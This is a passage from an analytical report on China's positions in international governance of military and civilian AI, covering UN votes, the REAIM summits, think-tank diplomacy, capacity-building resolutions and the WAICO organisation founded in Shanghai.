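Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China among the countries that abstained in 2023. China's position in the 2024 vote on military AI has to be inferred, because the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) gives only totals. According to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, only North Korea and Russia opposed the text in the earlier committee vote, and China was not among the six countries that abstained. China therefore either voted in favour or did not vote.

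The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every country that opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained in December 2025. China is not among them, and it took part in other votes at the same meeting. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. China and the United States had therefore already taken opposite positions on whether the UN should discuss military AI when both declined to endorse Pathways to Action two months later.

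In resolution 80/58, the General Assembly mainly set up more talks. It went further in its autonomous weapons resolution, asking members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China abstained, neither blocking negotiations nor advancing them, which fits its position that they should wait until conditions are mature.

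China also abstained on a resolution about AI in NC3, the command systems for nuclear forces, RSIS reports. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems as a whole, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The voting record in the UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that China had abstained in committee on the full draft and on both paragraphs that members voted on separately. The other four permanent members of the Security Council (Britain, France, Russia and the United States) voted against the draft.

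In autumn 2026, countries voted again on autonomous weapons. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, almost the same number as the year before (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). At the end of October, the First Committee also passed a resolution proposed by China on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, the fourth such resolution China had submitted since 2021. In Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), Mao says the text calls for a stronger UN role, protects developing countries' right to use technology peacefully and asks states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. The subject is wider than military AI, but the resolution shows that China uses the General Assembly to promote its own rules as well as to respond to other countries' proposals.

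### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The talks that the Assembly had requested took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, with governments and nongovernmental organisations attending. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States stayed away. Participants discussed systems that help to identify targets or recommend courses of action to commanders, and many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment. They considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and voluntary pledges. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on what to do, but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

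China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke on the opening day. According to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. Shen asked for an "inclusive and consensus-based governance framework with universal participation", in which the UN would play "an appropriate role".

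The summary does not specify that role or mention any of the options under discussion, such as a ban on AI targeting. China could have suggested at the meeting who should negotiate, on what subject and by when. It supported the UN process by attending and speaking, which the United States did not do, but on this evidence it did little to move the process towards a particular rule.

The emphasis on consensus matters because UN forums follow different procedures. The General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of major military powers, as it did in 2025, but the resolution does not bind them. The CCW can produce binding rules, but it works by consensus, so one member can weaken or block a text. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries at the CCW's November 2026 review conference backed talks aimed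 at regulating autonomous weapons by 2028, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the final agreement. China's preference for consensus is therefore partly a preference for rules it could block. The procedure also appeals to China's rivals because it gives them the same power.

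### Why did China decline?

The nuclear clause could explain China's refusal in Seoul. It was new in 2024, and it covered "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, not only the decision to use them. Two months later, China accepted the narrower principle in the Biden–Xi statement, and in 2025 it abstained on the broader NC3 resolution. This is consistent with a government that accepts human control over the final decision but does not want outsiders to set conditions for the systems around it. However, the clause does not explain why China also declined to endorse Pathways to Action in 2026, since RSIS notes that the document leaves out human control over nuclear decisions.

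A preference for the UN fits China's official language much better, and the military AI resolutions are evidence for it. Lee reported that after the Seoul summit, South Korean officials planned to use the Blueprint as the basis for taking the subject to the General Assembly. RSIS describes the resulting resolutions as an effort to bring ideas from REAIM to more states. China did not oppose the 2024 resolution and supported the 2025 one, so it was willing to back related ideas from the same sponsors once they reached the UN.

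But the UN texts were less demanding than the Blueprint, so the two differed in content as well as forum. A government can vote for a three-day meeting without accepting any particular limit on its weapons, whereas the Blueprint included recommendations on how states should manage them. The choice of forum cannot fully explain China's positions, because China abstained on autonomous weapons and NC3 inside the UN and endorsed the Call to Action outside it.

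Distrust of Western-led forums, one of Jin's explanations, is hard to distinguish from a preference for the UN, because either would lead China to vote in much the same way. The list of endorsers gives this explanation some support, since most are European countries or American allies. China might also object to a forum that leaves out Russia, given its calls for universal participation, though its officials did not give this as a reason. But China endorsed a text at a summit in the Netherlands in 2023 and later supported a Dutch and South Korean resolution, so it evidently does not reject proposals simply because of who makes them. Pakistan, a close partner of China, endorsed Pathways to Action.

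China's wish to stay free to develop weapons explains more of its record, and it fits China's choices at both REAIM and the United Nations. China supported the general Call to Action and a resolution that set up talks. It withheld support from the more detailed Blueprint, a resolution pointing towards negotiations on autonomous weapons, and one demanding oversight of nuclear systems. Human Rights Watch counts China among the countries investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons, which gives China a reason to be careful about such commitments.

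China's refusal to endorse Pathways to Action is hard to explain by the document's content. According to RSIS, the document asks states to apply international law, test military AI systems throughout their life cycle and keep humans responsible for them. China had already made similar demands in its 2021 position paper, so endorsing them would have committed it to little that was new. The forum may well have mattered more than the content. The American decision to stay out may also have made refusal easier, because by endorsing the document, China would have accepted a commitment that its main rival had not.

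The most likely explanation for China's position is that it is wary of specific limits and prefers forums where it has a vote and, in the CCW, a veto, but this is an inference. China could clarify its reasons by naming the paragraphs of the REAIM documents it cannot accept or by proposing the same text at the UN.

### Xiao Qian at A Coruña

CISS also took part in the 2026 summit, where Xiao Qian spoke on a panel about confidence-building measures for military AI while Li led the government delegation. According to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026), she drew on "China's principles and policy positions" to explain the country's views on managing the risks of military AI, and described what CISS's dialogue with American experts had done to advance confidence-building measures.

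Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, who later co-wrote the school's commentary on the summit, moderated the expert panel. The other speakers were Pawan Anand, a retired Indian major general, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University in Washington. China thus had an official who could speak for the government and a scholar who could explain its position to other experts and discuss unofficial work with Americans.

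This is good evidence on the message test, because CISS itself described her remarks as based on state policy. An independent think tank would be more likely to present its researcher's views as her own. The description does not show that the foreign ministry sent Xiao, approved her remarks or told her in advance that China would not endorse the document. A scholar can draw on published principles without instructions. She also did more than repeat the official message, since the dialogue with the Americans is CISS's own project and does not appear in the ministry's statement.

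Her subject was close to the documents that China had declined to endorse. The Seoul Blueprint included confidence-building measures, which CISS has spent years developing with American counterparts. Xiao could naturally have said whether China objected to the measures themselves or to the summit as a place to agree on them, but CISS's account does not mention Pathways to Action or China's decision. She was more direct about Beijing's approach in her September 2026 article on the dialogue with Washington.

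She also met Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, at the summit and discussed possible cooperation on AI. The meeting fits the official preference for the UN, although UNIDIR does research and does not negotiate rules.

In its wider work, CISS starts with a much smaller group than the universal participation that Chinese officials call for. Its longest-running talks are with Americans, and Sun Chenghao's proposed extension of the Biden–Xi principle would cover the five permanent members of the Security Council but leave out other nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan. China's government also negotiates with Washington, so this is not a break with official policy. The CISS approach could produce limits sooner because fewer countries would have to agree, but the countries left out could object to it on the same grounds Jin raised against REAIM.

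## Equal access to AI: the 2023 initiative and the UN capacity-building resolution

Developing countries' access to AI was a minor subject in China's 2021 position paper, under the last of eight headings. Xi Jinping made it a main theme in October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which deals with AI in general and has one sentence on military uses. The table compares the main claims in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) with the position paper.

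| Subject | What China calls for in 2023 | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Every country may develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. | Broader. China had asked states to remove barriers to peaceful technology. |
| Groups and barriers | No ideological lines, "exclusive groups", technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. | Partly new. China had already opposed ideological lines and barriers. |
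| Open source | Share AI technologies with the public on open-source terms. | New. |
| Testing | Test and assess AI by level of risk, and manage it by tier and category. | Tiers are old. Testing by risk is new. |
| Human control | Developers should make sure AI always remains under human control. | Restated, but for all AI and not only weapons. |
| Institution | Discuss, within the UN framework, an international institution to govern AI. | New. China had asked for a universal regime without choosing a forum. |

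An equal right to develop AI protects a country from obstruction, but a country without large data centres still cannot train an advanced model. In the 2023 initiative, China calls for assistance to developing countries but specifies no amounts, donors or deadlines.

The other new proposals are also loosely worded. China does not say who would test AI systems or what would put a system in a higher tier. It supports "discussions" about an institution but does not say what powers the institution should have.

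### Resolution 78/311

The UN General Assembly took up the question of means on 1 July 2024, when it adopted resolution 78/311 on capacity-building. China had tabled the draft six days earlier with 27 other countries, none of them Western. The draft, published in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), contains these main requests:

- Developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", should offer more training, technical assistance, joint research and transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms".
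- All countries should provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI.
- Governments should consider both the benefits and the risks of open-source AI, and protect linguistic diversity in the data used to train models.
- UN agencies should give developing countries tailored help, and the Secretary-General should report on the difficulties those countries face.

The resolution does not bind states or create a fund, so a government could support every paragraph without spending anything. The Secretary-General had to prepare the report within existing resources. "Mutually agreed terms" means the owner of a technology can refuse to share it or can charge for it.

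The sponsors also limited the resolution to non-military AI. This probably made agreement easier, but the boundary is hard to draw, and the draft has no rule for training with both civilian and military uses. A course in recognising objects in satellite images, for example, could help a ministry survey crops or an army find targets.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. According to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, it had more than 140 sponsors by then, including the United States. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

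The wording helps to explain this agreement. The draft refers several times to human rights and once to intellectual property, and it leaves out the initiative's phrases about exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures. But the two governments did not necessarily agree on what the text meant. On the day of its adoption, Fu Cong cited the passage on a non-discriminatory business environment to argue against a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

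Fu Cong also said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The draft supports a central UN role only in "international development cooperation". China had won broad support for helping poorer countries through the UN, but not for giving the UN authority over AI.

### From an action plan to an organisation

China followed the resolution with programmes of its own. On 25 September 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted in New York. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the plan as having ten points in five areas: infrastructure, models and their applications, training, data, and safety.

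Wang also proposed a Group of Friends, the UN's term for an informal group of countries that promote a shared cause. China and Zambia launched it on 3 December 2024, with representatives of more than 80 countries present. By May 2026 it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026). These figures show regular activity on a small scale, but not what the participants were able to do afterwards.

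The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as a possible "international public good", meaning something that should benefit all countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

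A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but no major Western economy. Eight more countries joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the agreement article by article. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, building capacity, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. Each member will pay an annual contribution, and the organisation may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if its council approves.

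The council will try to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so China will have no formal veto. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which allows an early start. But with three members, two would form a quorum, and Magliveras warns that WAICO could then become little more than a bilateral arrangement.

WAICO differs from the institution that China described in 2023. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system, whereas the 2023 initiative supported discussions within the UN framework. WAICO's members still undertake to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) stresses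 that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

Still, China had called for "universal participation" and "broad consensus" when it discussed military AI, but WAICO began with fewer countries than the 45 that endorsed the REAIM document from A Coruña. These numbers do not directly measure support, because joining an organisation is a greater commitment than endorsing a declaration and WAICO is open to every state. WAICO's launch does show that China is willing to start outside the UN with a limited group when it leads the project. Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal are on both lists, which suggests that some developing countries see no need to choose between WAICO and REAIM.

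At the 2026 conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). That is about 1,000 a year, many more than the Group of Friends' workshops had reached. Xi also promised cooperation centres with six regional groupings and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The conference produced two more action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

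### The divided vote of November 2026

Magliveras notes that the General Assembly now passes resolutions on AI and development every year. In August 2025 it set the terms for a new scientific panel on AI and a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make binding rules. The Dialogue first met in July 2026.

Russia then proposed a resolution supporting both bodies. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions. On either count, fewer than half of the countries taking part voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

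China voted for the draft, along with Brazil, Egypt and India, according to a report by the Russian news agency TASS in Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper. The report lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, but not China.

Like resolution 78/311, the Russian draft covers non-military AI and calls for technology transfer and a narrower digital divide. But it also calls for the UN to have a central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI and for stronger "digital sovereignty", according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). The General Assembly had adopted both the American draft of March 2024 and the Chinese draft of July 2024 without a vote.

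Opponents gave several reasons:

- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had properly discussed it.
- Canada, for itself, Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, argued instead that some countries opposed giving priority to developing countries and did not want the text to express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology.

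The vote is a poor measure of support for capacity-building itself, because the sponsor was different, the text went further on the UN's role, and the American government had since turned against global governance of AI. Zambia's abstention is more revealing, because Zambia is China's partner in the Group of Friends and a founding member of WAICO. It objected that poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. Resolution 78/311 had not provided money either.

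### Access and risk in CISS's work

Fu Ying defended open-source AI at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said that openness, despite its risks, helps people find and fix weaknesses quickly, and that she was more worried that some large companies' models were completely opaque. She presented this as the view of Chinese academics and companies. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness made problems easier to find.

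China's government also supports open source, but its 2023 initiative places that support in the passage on equal rights. Fu Ying added a safety argument to the argument about access. Her point is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them, because a developer who discovers a dangerous fault cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

She also used the official texts selectively. When she mentioned the 2023 initiative, she emphasized beneficial development and testing by level of risk rather than equal rights. She cited the UN resolution in an answer about the dangers of AI. She then listed geopolitical interference as a third concern for AI safety, after the risks of using and developing AI. On this view, American restrictions are dangerous as well as unfair, because they prevent the cooperation needed to keep AI under control.

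CISS gave developing countries more attention in its session with the Carnegie Endowment that April. Lu Chuanying, a non-resident fellow at CISS, said developing countries face a "dual challenge" because they are eager to use AI for development but often cannot manage its risks. Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie explained three views within the US government on AI exports. The points of agreement CISS reported did not include exports or aid.

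The centre also devoted a podcast episode, *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), to the Shanghai conference. In it, Xiao Qian and two guests discussed WAICO, the 5,000 training places and whether the United States could work with the new organisation. The segment on why capacity-building matters lasts about nine minutes, roughly twice as long as most others. The introduction uses language close to official wording and presents WAICO as a way to strengthen the voice of developing countries.

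Xiao's September 2026 article on the dialogue with Washington has a very different emphasis. She divides the agenda into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. She considers misuse, especially cyberattacks and biological threats, the most promising place to start. Her discussion of social effects covers children, jobs and education in China and the United States. She does not discuss access for developing countries, and she mentions WAICO only as a source of mistrust, because some people in Washington see it as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains.

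Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference made four main points, on openness, safety, inclusiveness and global governance, and announced the training places. Xiao quotes the passage on safety and leaves out the rest. Global Times opened its report on the speech with openness and international cooperation.

In these texts, CISS gives capacity-building less weight than official diplomacy does when it addresses Americans, and more when it explains Chinese policy to a general audience. This is partly because an article about talks between two advanced AI powers has little need to discuss training courses for other countries, and partly because CISS is a security centre. But the Chinese government separates capacity-building from security less sharply. The foreign ministry lists its capacity-building plan beside its military AI submission on the arms control department's page, *Artificial Intelligence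 Issues*, and Fu Cong headed that department before going to the UN.

### Influence, markets and export controls

Critics argue that capacity-building mainly serves China. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, collects three such assessments. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues that WAICO will make China's approach to AI, including state control of information, seem normal. Members could then promote that approach in more influential forums. He points out that organisations gain influence by training officials and setting standards as well as by making rules.

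Veronika Blablová of CEIAS expects China to gain more partners, regular support for its positions at the UN, and new markets for Chinese AI. But she doubts that WAICO has added much so far, describing it as mostly a collection of projects that China already ran with individual countries. Governments might still join, she says, because WAICO may give them AI capabilities they lack, and because frequent changes in American policy can make China look like the more predictable supplier.

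Supporters reply that the help is real. Song Yang, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, told the state-owned Global Times that cheap Chinese models lower the cost of entry for less developed countries. The newspaper also reported that agencies in more than 40 countries had used China's weather-warning technology. A useful service can also win influence for its provider, so these benefits do not refute the critics.

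Open models complicate the charge of dependence, because a ministry that has downloaded one can keep running it without Beijing's permission. This gives China less leverage than a service it could switch off. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, adds that free models are hard to profit from. However, Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread more through infrastructure and the use of models than through documents. A country that builds its public services around Chinese systems might find it expensive to switch, even if the model itself was free.

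The link with export controls is easier to establish, since Fu Cong made it at the UN on the day the Assembly adopted the resolution. China is a main target of American technology restrictions, so a rule against them would help Chinese companies directly. It would help developing countries mainly if those companies offered them better or cheaper products. Fu Cong argued that restrictions harm everyone by splitting the world's technical standards and rules. That may be true, but removing the restrictions would not pay for the data centres, electricity or trained staff that many poorer countries need.
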